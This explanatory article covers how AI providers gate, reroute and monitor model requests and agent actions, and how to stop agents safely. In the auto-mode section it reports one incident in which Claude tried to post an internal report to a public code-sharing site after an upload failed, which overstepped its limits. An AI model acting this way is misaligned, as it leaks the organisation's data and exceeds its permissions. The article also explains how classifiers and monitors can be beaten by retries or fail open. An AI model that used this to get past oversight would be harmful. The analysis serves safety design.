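A pause works well when something irrelevant triggered the gate. In its apps, Anthropic lets Fable users turn off automatic switching to another model. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry it on Fable, or send it unchanged to a less capable model. If a virology paper in someone's folder triggered the biology gate, they could remove the paper and keep using Fable. But a pause also lets an attacker keep rewording the request, and it doesn't help when an agent is working overnight with nobody there to edit.

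A partial answer, like those OpenAI trains its models to give with safe completion, suits requests whose dangerous part can be separated from the rest. The system has to tell the reader that something is missing. A laboratory protocol with an undisclosed gap could be worse than no protocol, because the reader might follow it.

A less capable model can give a complete answer, and for an easy question the answer may be just as good. For a hard question, the answer may be wrong in ways the user can't detect.

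A person can consider facts that the system lacks, but people are slow and in short supply. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each risky command. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how these approvals became the bottleneck once sessions lasted for hours or many ran in parallel. Someone supervising ten agents will probably either delay them all or start approving commands without reading them.

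### What makes a fallback safe

A fallback model should lack the ability that the gate restricts, so the choice of model can depend on the subject. Anthropic currently sends Fable's blocked requests about biology, chemistry and AI development to Opus 5, but sends those about offensive cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8. It doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that Opus 5 is already too good at attacking software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 70% for Opus 5 on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on known browser flaws.

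According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks when its gates are on, because the system hands those tasks to Opus 4.8. An attacker can therefore get roughly Opus 4.8's level of help without defeating Fable's gates. If that level of help were dangerous, the handover would only slow the harm.

The fallback also has to be available when the system needs it. A weaker model with no spare capacity is not a working fallback.

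The system also must not restart the work that the gate stopped. If the office agent halts after paying nine of ten invoices and a second model receives the original instruction, the second model may pay those nine again. With text, the second model may continue the forbidden answer from where the first one stopped and finish it.

Finally, the user should be able to tell that a fallback happened. The vaccine researcher might reasonably trust a surprising answer from the strongest model but check the same answer from a weaker one. A user who doesn't know about the switch also can't switch back, report a false block or work out why the answers got worse.

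### How Claude hands over a stopped request

As of late November 2026, fallback is off by default for developers who call Claude through its API. Unless a developer turns it on, a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response with no answer in it. The response usually names one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other general harms. The category can be blank, so Anthropic tells developers to detect refusals from the stop reason instead.

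With fallback set to its default, the API passes the request to whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category. Developers can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. They must choose from a list Anthropic publishes for each model, so they can't name an equally dangerous model with weaker gates. If every model they named declines, the user gets the last one's refusal.

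Requests for the model's reasoning have no recommended fallback, presumably because Anthropic wants to protect that reasoning and a different model could not supply it. Harmless software can trigger this category by accident, for example if its template asks the model to fill in a field labelled "reasoning". Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt to ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result.

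#### Before an answer and partway through

If the gate acts before Fable has written anything, the fallback model receives the same request. The response identifies the model that answered, and a marker at the start records which model declined and in what category. The user waits a little longer because the response can't begin until the second attempt does.

If a stop comes mid-answer in a streaming application, which shows text as the model writes it, the text already on the screen stays there. The API inserts a marker, and the fallback model continues from the partial text. If the application is not streaming, the API leaves out the partial text, and the fallback model answers from the beginning without seeing it.

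Continuing is smoother for the reader, but it looks like the weaker safeguard. Fable might write the difficult part of a dangerous protocol before its gate stops it, leaving only the routine steps for Opus to add. Opus's own gates and refusal training may prevent this. The user also already has the partial text and could paste it into any other model, so most of the risk comes from having shown that text.

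Before the user's next message, the application has to drop some of what the first model produced:

| Produced before the handover | What the application does with it |
|---|---|
| Text | Keeps it |
| The first model's private reasoning | Drops it |
| Requests for the developer's own software to do something | Drops them |
| Actions run on Anthropic's servers, such as a search | Keeps them if they have a result, drops them if not |
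| The handover marker | Keeps it exactly where it was |

Dropping the reasoning loses little, because most fallback models can't read it. For example, only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning.

The rule about the developer's own software matters more for an agent. If the office agent requested a payment just before the stop, the request disappears and the fallback model decides again whether to pay. That is the right behavior if the payment never happened. But some software might make the payment as soon as the request appears in the stream. The developer would then need another way to tell the fallback model about the payment, or the model could pay the same invoice twice.

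#### Staying with the fallback model

For about an hour after a handover, the API sends later turns of that conversation directly to the fallback model, Opus, if those turns also have fallback turned on. This avoids the delay and expense of trying Fable again, since its gate would probably trigger again on the original request. To identify the conversation, the API stores a hash (a short code computed from the messages) and the name of the model that answered. It does not store the messages themselves for this purpose.

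These later turns carry no handover marker because no model declined during them. A program that checks only for markers will count them as Fable's answers, so it should read the field that names the answering model. The API may also try Fable again at any time.

In Anthropic's own apps, the model picker stays on Opus until the user changes it. A researcher who asks about viruses and then about a travel budget will get the weaker model for both, unless they switch back or start a new conversation before asking about the budget.

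#### When the fallback model is overloaded

The API does not try the fallback model if that model is overloaded or if the developer has used up their allowance for it. The user gets the original refusal, which may name a model the developer can call directly.

Suppose a company sends Fable 1,000 requests a minute and is allowed 100 a minute on Opus. If the gates stop 5% of its requests, 50 a minute go to Opus, which is well within the allowance. If a new virology project raises the share to 20%, 200 a minute would need to go to Opus, so half of the stopped requests come back as refusals. The gates will seem stricter to the staff, even though the gates have not changed.

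Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and sending an alert when the gap between them grows. It also warns that the fallback setting does not carry over to calls that an agent's tools make to other models. Each of those calls needs its own setting, as does any code that retries after an error. Otherwise, most of an agent's work could run without a fallback even if its main task has one.

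### When the gate itself breaks

An overloaded fallback gives the user too little help but doesn't let anything dangerous through, whereas a broken gate might. A gate *fails open* if requests pass unchecked while it is broken, and *fails closed* if no requests pass.

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as it stood in October 2024, describes a filter for the Azure OpenAI service that fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message that the content was not filtered. Developers can make the whole system fail closed by having their application check for this message and withhold the text. Without that check, the application will show users unfiltered text.

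OpenAI recommends the opposite for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. Its *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to review each action against the approved scope before it runs, and to "fail closed when review is unavailable". If the reviewing software crashes, somebody must repair it before the agent can act again.

For mild harms, failing closed can be worse than failing open, even though it sounds safer. A service with a million requests a day receives about 42,000 in an hour. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that fails open for an hour lets through about four harmful requests. With the invented penalties used earlier, 10,000 for a miss and 10 for a false block, those misses add up to about 42,000, while blocking everyone for the hour adds up to about 420,000.

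The comparison changes if attackers notice the outage. If they raised the share of harmful requests to one in 1,000, the two harms would be about equal. Attackers may also be able to cause the failure, for example by finding text that takes a filter longer to check than its time limit allows. It therefore makes sense for the same service to fail closed on weapons and irreversible actions, and perhaps to fail open on rude language.

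Some safeguards let actions through before checking them even when working normally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. The agent does not wait for the monitor's result, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. This keeps the agent fast, but it means a slow monitor has some of the same effect as a gate that fails open.

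### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible gates for cybersecurity and biology, and a hidden measure for requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) published extracts from the original system card the next day. Anthropic wrote in the card that users would not see the measure, and that Fable would answer these requests itself, less effectively than it could, rather than pass them to another model.

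Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's list of methods. Anthropic might alter the prompt, use *steering vectors* (directions added to the model's activations to change its behaviour), or give the model a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it restricted this work because Fable could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The company's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

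AI researchers objected within hours. By 10 June, Anthropic had decided to make the measure visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology.

#### The case for hiding a limit

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false blocks.

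The argument is reasonable. Each visible refusal shows an attacker that a particular wording failed, which is one reason for a wide safety margin. If attackers can't see the boundary, the margin can be narrower. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned that users might see more false blocks while it refined the visible version.

Secretly weakening a model's answers delays an attacker longer when the quality of those answers is harder to measure. If Fable normally solved 80% of an attacker's engineering tasks and 60% when Anthropic weakened it, the attacker would need to try roughly 80 tasks with each of two wordings to have a good chance of telling which one avoids the weakening. If refusals were visible, a handful of tries would probably be enough.

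#### The case against

Honest users would need just as many tries to discover that Anthropic was weakening their answers. A researcher whose training code performs badly might conclude that the idea was wrong and abandon it. The estimate of 0.03% understates the harm, because everyone working on related problems would have to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or deliberate.

Some of the critics Goldman quotes objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Others objected to the restriction itself, which a notice does not remove. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was increasing an imbalance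 of power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if some were competitive, but made a serious mistake in hiding it. This seems right. The case for secrecy is strongest when nearly everyone affected is an attacker, but requests about training infrastructure come largely from people doing ordinary engineering. Anthropic also promised a visible replacement within the same week, so hiding the restriction can't have saved it much time.

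### What the fallbacks did to benchmark scores

Even visible stops made Fable 5 hard to measure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, some independent testers let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable's gates stopped, so the score combined both models' answers. Others counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

The fallback affected some scores much more than others. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable at 75.14% overall with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the fallback lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Opus had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers on that test when the fallback was on.

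On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which its gates had handed work to Opus. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what.

Testers could still measure Fable on the questions it answered, so *The Batch* goes slightly too far in concluding that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. Those questions are not a fair sample, though, because the gates had removed many of the questions on biology and cybersecurity. A fair comparison has to give other models the same subset, as the testers did for Agents' Last Exam. If Anthropic had kept its hidden measure, nobody outside the company could have identified that subset for questions on AI development.

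Blended scores have since appeared in comparisons between companies. When OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on a set of professional health questions, it used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable refused. The published combined score was 58.1%, while Opus 5 scored 56.4% by itself. OpenAI discloses the substitution in a footnote, but a reader who looks only at the table would take the 58.1% for Fable's own result.

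One gap in the results came from a data-retention rule, not the gates. The ARC Prize Foundation withheld its verified tests of abstract reasoning because Anthropic required permission to keep users' prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the private questions.

### How OpenAI reroutes conversations

OpenAI also faced a dispute over silent switching in September 2025, when it began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch to a different model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). It switched for one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

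The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from people who were paying to use a particular model and could not turn off the switching.

The aim here was to give a vulnerable person a better answer, not to remove a dangerous ability. Speed matters for this too. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), by October the company had been using its slower reasoning models for conversations that showed acute distress. It planned to use the faster GPT-5 Instant instead for people who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. A silent switch is easier to defend when the replacement is meant to be better, but these users still couldn't tell why ChatGPT's manner had suddenly changed.

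For cybersecurity, OpenAI's early design was closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how classifiers sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only the newest test version of the command-line program showed a notice, although the API logs showed which model had answered. The checks applied to whole accounts, so a flagged user could lose the stronger model for unrelated work. OpenAI planned to judge individual requests in most cases and let people regain access by verifying their identity.

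By June 2026, OpenAI was giving users more choice. When a request to GPT-5.6 needed extra checks, OpenAI warned the user, who could wait or retry with a faster model that might be less capable. OpenAI still pauses suspicious answers from GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to check them further.

| System | What happens to flagged work | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, emotional topics, September 2025 | A different model answers that message | Nothing, unless they ask |
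| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, early 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers | At first, a notice in one program |
| GPT-6 Astra, suspected misuse | The answer pauses, then resumes or stops | A delay, then the answer or a block |
| Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's apps | Usually, Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 answers | A notice and the answering model's name |

Anthropic's approach quickly gives most blocked users an answer, but a weaker one. OpenAI's extra check delays harmless users but lets the strongest model finish. OpenAI's approach is better for someone with a hard but legitimate question if the extra check is accurate. If the check wrongly blocks many requests, Anthropic's users are better off, since an answer from Opus is usually more useful than none.

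### When OpenAI brings in people

The right person to ask depends on whom the stop protects. If an agent seems to be exceeding its instructions, the user may suffer and is also well placed to judge. When Astra's monitor detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be able to review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume, but through the API the task just stops. OpenAI cannot always give a detailed explanation, because it has promised some customers not to retain their data.

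OpenAI's own staff decide the difficult cases when the user is the suspected attacker, because asking that user for permission would be pointless. OpenAI can cut off a single API user instead of a whole organisation only if the developer has given each user a separate identifier. Before doing so, it sends warnings and has a person review the case. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers of possible violence look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, and pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. The criteria for contacting the police are flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, method and time in a conversation. Banned users can appeal.

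In self-harm cases, a friend may be able to help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a contact in advance. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. A small team reviews the case before any message is sent. The message gives only the general reason and contains no part of the chat.

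OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. A person in crisis may send dozens of messages in that time, and ChatGPT has to answer each one. Human reviewers can bring in further help, but ChatGPT's immediate answers still have to be safe.

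## Stopping an action part-way and reaching a safe state

A user who receives half an answer has usually lost little, but if the office agent halts halfway through paying a supplier, the money may have left the account without being recorded in the books. A gate on actions therefore has to bring the work to a *safe state*, a condition the system can stay in after a stop without causing harm. Machine builders have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers, and their standards distinguish several ways of stopping.

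### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how they apply to the company's robot arms:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the arm to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the arm to rest under control but leaves the power on, so the arm keeps its place on its planned path.

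A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the control system, so it works even when the controls are faulty. It is safe only if the machine is harmless without power and can do no damage while it slows down. The motor maker JVL describes it as an uncontrolled stop, and the equipment maker Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a stop. A conveyor moving at 2 metres a second that takes three seconds to coast to a stop travels another 3 metres. If its motor braked it in half a second, it would travel only half a metre. Cutting the power can even create the hazard, as when a crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet drops its load.

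Category 1 suits such machines better, but it works only if the controls can still finish the stop. Category 2 also requires the controls to keep working afterwards, because a fault could start the machine again. This is presumably why the standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. According to JVL, the choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the machine, and the emergency stop must override every other function in every mode.

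An operator can stop a software agent in roughly the same three ways: kill its process, let it finish or undo the current step before removing its access, or pause it with its logins and its place in the task intact. Pausing is the most convenient, but if a planted email has hijacked the office agent, the agent can start paying the fraudster again as soon as somebody presses "resume". Killing the process works whatever the agent is trying to do, but the agent can't clean up, and commands it has already sent to other computers keep running, like the coasting conveyor.

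### Handing over to a verified controller

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so its safety system has to hand control to something else. In 1998, Danbing Seto and colleagues described a general design for this called *Simplex*. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, verified one stands by. A switch hands control to the simpler controller before the capable one can put the machine in a state from which the simpler one could not recover.

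The timing of the handover matters as much as the quality of the backup. A trolley heading for a wall at 4 metres a second needs 4 metres to stop if its backup controller can slow it by 2 metres a second every second. If the switch checks the trolley's position ten times a second, the trolley can travel another 0.4 metres between checks, so the switch has to be set to hand over at least 4.4 metres from the wall. If the handover happens at 3 metres, the trolley will hit the wall even if the backup works as designed.

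If the safety argument covers only the switch and the backup, a developer can retrain or replace the capable controller without redoing the argument. This would be very useful for AI systems, whose models change every few months. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (September 2026) worked out when the argument is independent of the controller. Their *generator* is any untrusted component that proposes actions, including a language model. They call an action *viable* if it follows the rules and leaves the backup able to take over.

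One common kind of gate does not give this independence. It tests each proposed action separately, with, say, a 5% chance of passing an action that is not viable. If the generator may try again after a rejection, it gets another 5% chance each time. After *k* independent attempts at non-viable actions, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for 50. The generator doesn't have to be malicious, because retrying is how developers normally run such systems. If the tests all make the same mistakes, retrying adds nothing, but nobody can count on that.

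Wan and colleagues prove that the gate has to control a different probability, the chance that the whole set of actions it would allow contains even one that is not viable. If it does, no generator can do worse than that figure, even one that knows the true state of the world and picks the most harmful action in the set. A guarantee for a whole run needs two further conditions. The generator must have no way round the gate, and engineers must have established the safety of the fallback in advance. The chance of breaking the rules at any point in the run is then at most

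$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is ever wrong, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the gate miscalculates at step *t*, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback's safety argument. Suppose $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ are each 0.1%. If the gate's calculation is exact, the total is 0.2% however long the run is. If the calculation has a 0.01% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, the total rises to 10.2%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend an exact calculation, such as checking an amount against a limit, so that all the statistical uncertainty is in the estimate of the situation.

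A worse generator makes the fallback take over more often but doesn't change this bound. Simplex is the special case in which the controller makes one proposal per step, the gate has access to the full state and the switching rule is fixed, so only $\eta$ remains.

The gate can easily lose its independence from the model. If it skips its check whenever the model reports high confidence, it will never check a model that always reports high confidence. But letting the model narrow the set of allowed actions is harmless, because the smaller set contains no new dangers.

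#### When the gate cannot tell what has happened

Suppose the office agent sends a payment and the connection to the bank drops. If the payment failed, the agent should send it again. If it succeeded, sending it again pays the supplier twice. Wan and colleagues prove that for any two situations like these,

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of allowing the action when it is unsafe, $\beta$ is the chance of withholding it when it is safe, and $\delta$ measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the dropped connection looks the same either way, $\delta$ is 0. A gate that allows 90% of the retries that are needed will then also allow at least 90% of the retries that pay twice. A better classifier cannot help, because the information is missing.

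The designer can avoid this choice by giving every payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once, which makes resending the payment safe in both situations. Without such references, the agent can leave the payment alone until a person has checked with the bank.

The theorem takes the set of viable actions and the safe fallback as given. A developer can calculate this set for payments from a list of approved suppliers and amounts, but nobody can calculate the set of harmless texts for emails, for the same reasons that exact gates on open-ended output are difficult. Many software agents also have no verified fallback except to do nothing.

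### When doing nothing is not safe

Ray's model of gates on agents treats a block as a safe default because extra blocking can never violate a safety property. Ray states that this covers only external effects. It does not cover the delay a block causes, the agent's memory of the block, or any retries.

The reasoning is correct, but it covers only violations of the policy. A block can still leave the work in a harmful state. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new database table, copying them in batches and deleting each batch from the old table. A gate stops it after 600,000 records. The billing program, which still reads the old table, will now bill only 400,000 customers. Neither the agent nor the gate has violated the policy, but the company can't leave its database like this overnight.

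The usual remedy is to order the work so that a complete table exists at every point where the agent might stop, and the only step that can't be undone comes last. The agent copies every record first, keeps both tables up to date, switches the programs to the new table, and deletes the old one only after somebody has checked the result. The database could instead treat the migration as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but on a large database in constant use, that might lock out other programs for hours. A rule against splitting the customers between two tables would block the first batch and so the whole migration.

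Reordering doesn't help when a payment confirmation has to quote the bank's receipt. If a gate stops the office agent after the payment but before the confirmation, the supplier may hold back the goods, or a colleague may see an unpaid invoice and pay it again. The safest action is then to send the confirmation. The agent's stop procedure therefore needs a short list of finishing actions that remain possible after a stop, like the powered braking in category 1. If the gate stopped the agent because a forged email had hijacked it, the agent should not write the confirmation itself. Separate software could fill in a fixed template from the bank's receipt, much as the simple controller takes over in Simplex.

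Robots have the same difficulty. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed action can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. In their example, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and each fault needs a different correction. Choosing a recovery therefore requires diagnosing the fault, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to a recovery that does more harm than the original failure.

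### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car braked hard and steered to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her forward.

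Cruise had programmed its cars to either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which the standard response was to pull over.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found further errors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car dragged the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this because of an error in its estimated location. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked her as a person.

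The rule assumed that the car had diagnosed the collision correctly and that standing in traffic was the main remaining danger. Both assumptions hold after most minor collisions, so pulling over is a sensible default. But moving unnecessarily may injure someone under the car, which is much worse than blocking a lane by staying still unnecessarily. The software should therefore move the car only when there is good evidence that nobody is near the wheels. Failing to detect a person is poor evidence of that just after a collision.

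California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the collision detection. It said the updated software would have kept the car still after the collision on 2 October.

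Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to work out how often the fault might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would rarely reveal a fault that rare, so the stop rule has to be reasonably safe in cases its designers didn't foresee.

### The Waymo power cut

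On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

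Waymo reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. A company representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's transport authority, the SFCTA, said the surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to reach the company.

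Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and request remote help when they are uncertain how to proceed. Koopman thought the cars' software had not failed, and called the disruption an "operational management failure". Stopping to request help assumes that the car can wait safely and that somebody will answer soon. Both assumptions usually hold when one car needs help, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need it at the same time for the same reason. If 300 cars request help at once and the staff can answer 20 a minute, the last car waits 15 minutes, and by then the waiting cars are part of the traffic jam.

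Waymo suspended its service in the area during the outage, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. After the outage, it began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says the cars no longer need to contact remote staff at these junctions in a regional outage.

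This removes the bottleneck, along with the check that remote workers provided. The cars could be more dangerous as a result if those workers had often stopped them from making mistakes, but Waymo's account gives no figure for this. A company that runs thousands of software agents could face the same bottleneck. If every agent asks a person when a shared service behaves oddly, one outage could produce thousands of questions within a minute.

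### Claude Code's auto mode

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions. If auto mode is unavailable, the session starts in a mode that asks the user instead. A project's own settings cannot turn auto mode on, so downloading a project cannot remove a user's approval prompts that way.

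The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. The error rates that Anthropic published in 2026 show what the second stage contributes:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overstepping actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 invented ones |
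|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because it wanted agents to work for long periods without interruption.

Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, because they could sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Anthropic also leaves out the agent's tool results, which may contain planted instructions. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up the number of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the omitted material, the classifier caught fewer overstepping actions.

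The measured miss rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with invented dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that changes based on this work cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 ambiguous requests about running software infrastructure, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The testers chose cases in which the user's permission was unclear, and Anthropic's analysis found that the classifier is worst at judging consent. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, though it does support giving such an agent precise instructions.

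#### The limit on repeated blocks

When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for another approach but not to try to bypass the block. Letting the agent continue matters even with a false-block rate of 0.4%. If every block ended the session, a task with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of failing because of a false block, assuming the errors are independent.

Unlike in Simplex, the untrusted controller stays in charge after a block and chooses its own fallback, which can be a bad one. In an incident at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

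Retrying also raises the problem that Wan and colleagues identified. If the classifier missed 17% of overstepping actions and its errors were independent, an agent that made three such attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time, and an agent that made 20 would do so 98% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because the same classifier judges every attempt against the same user messages, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, a gate that allows retries needs to limit their number.

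If false blocks are independent, harmless actions would reach Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row about once in 16 million sets of three. Reaching that limit therefore nearly always means that the agent keeps trying to do something forbidden or that the task needs an action the classifier blocks. Reaching the limit of 20 blocks in a session is weaker evidence of a problem, because false blocks alone would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions.

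If Claude Code reaches either limit while running unattended, it ends the process, which resembles a category 0 stop. This is safe enough for most programming, since a developer can inspect the half-finished files later. For an agent halfway through the database migration, stopping this way could leave the billing program with 400,000 customers.

### Making work safe to stop

Whether a stop is safe depends largely on how the agent organised its work beforehand. Designers have several methods for making stops safe, each suited to a different kind of step.

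A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the work that the system can return to. Programmers routinely make checkpoints with version control, software that records successive versions of a project. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit a project's files without asking the classifier partly because version control lets people review the changes. Work done since the last checkpoint lacks this protection, so the classifier now receives a list of unsaved changes before it judges a command that could discard them. A checkpoint restores only what it recorded. Returning the office agent's files to their nine o'clock state doesn't recall an email it sent at ten, and may erase work a colleague did at half past nine.

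*Reversible staging* keeps an agent's work from having any outside effect until a final step. The agent drafts an email without sending it, or prepares a batch of payments for the bank to carry out at five o'clock. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode this way for research agents that run overnight and return finished code changes by morning for engineers to review. If a gate stops one of these agents part-way, nothing outside its workspace has changed. Staging works less well if each step depends on an outside reaction to the previous one, such as a supplier's reply.

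A *compensating action* offsets a step that nobody can undo. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the idea for databases in 1987. They divided a long transaction into short ones, each with its own compensating transaction. If the work stops after the third step, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Here is how this might work for an invoice:

| Last completed step | Problem if the agent stops here | How to reach a safe state |
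|---|---|---|
| Drafted the payment | None | Keep or delete the draft |
| Reserved the money | Other payments may fail | Release the reservation |
| Paid the right supplier | Somebody may pay again | Mark the invoice paid and send the confirmation |
| Paid a fraudster | The money may soon be gone | Ask the bank to recall the payment |

In the third row, the agent has to continue to reach a safe state, because asking for the money back would only cause another problem. In the fourth, the compensation may fail, because a bank can't always recover the money. Compensating actions also go through the gate, so it has to allow them after a stop. But a fraudster could steal money by triggering a "refund" to an account of their choice. The designer should therefore decide in advance what each compensation may do and keep a record outside the agent of which steps the agent has completed.

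### How carefully people approve actions

If a step can't be undone or adequately compensated for, the remaining safeguard is to ask a person first. This helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic tested this in 2026 with 1,053 paid testers doing programming tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

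The testers also became less careful with practice. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught just six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

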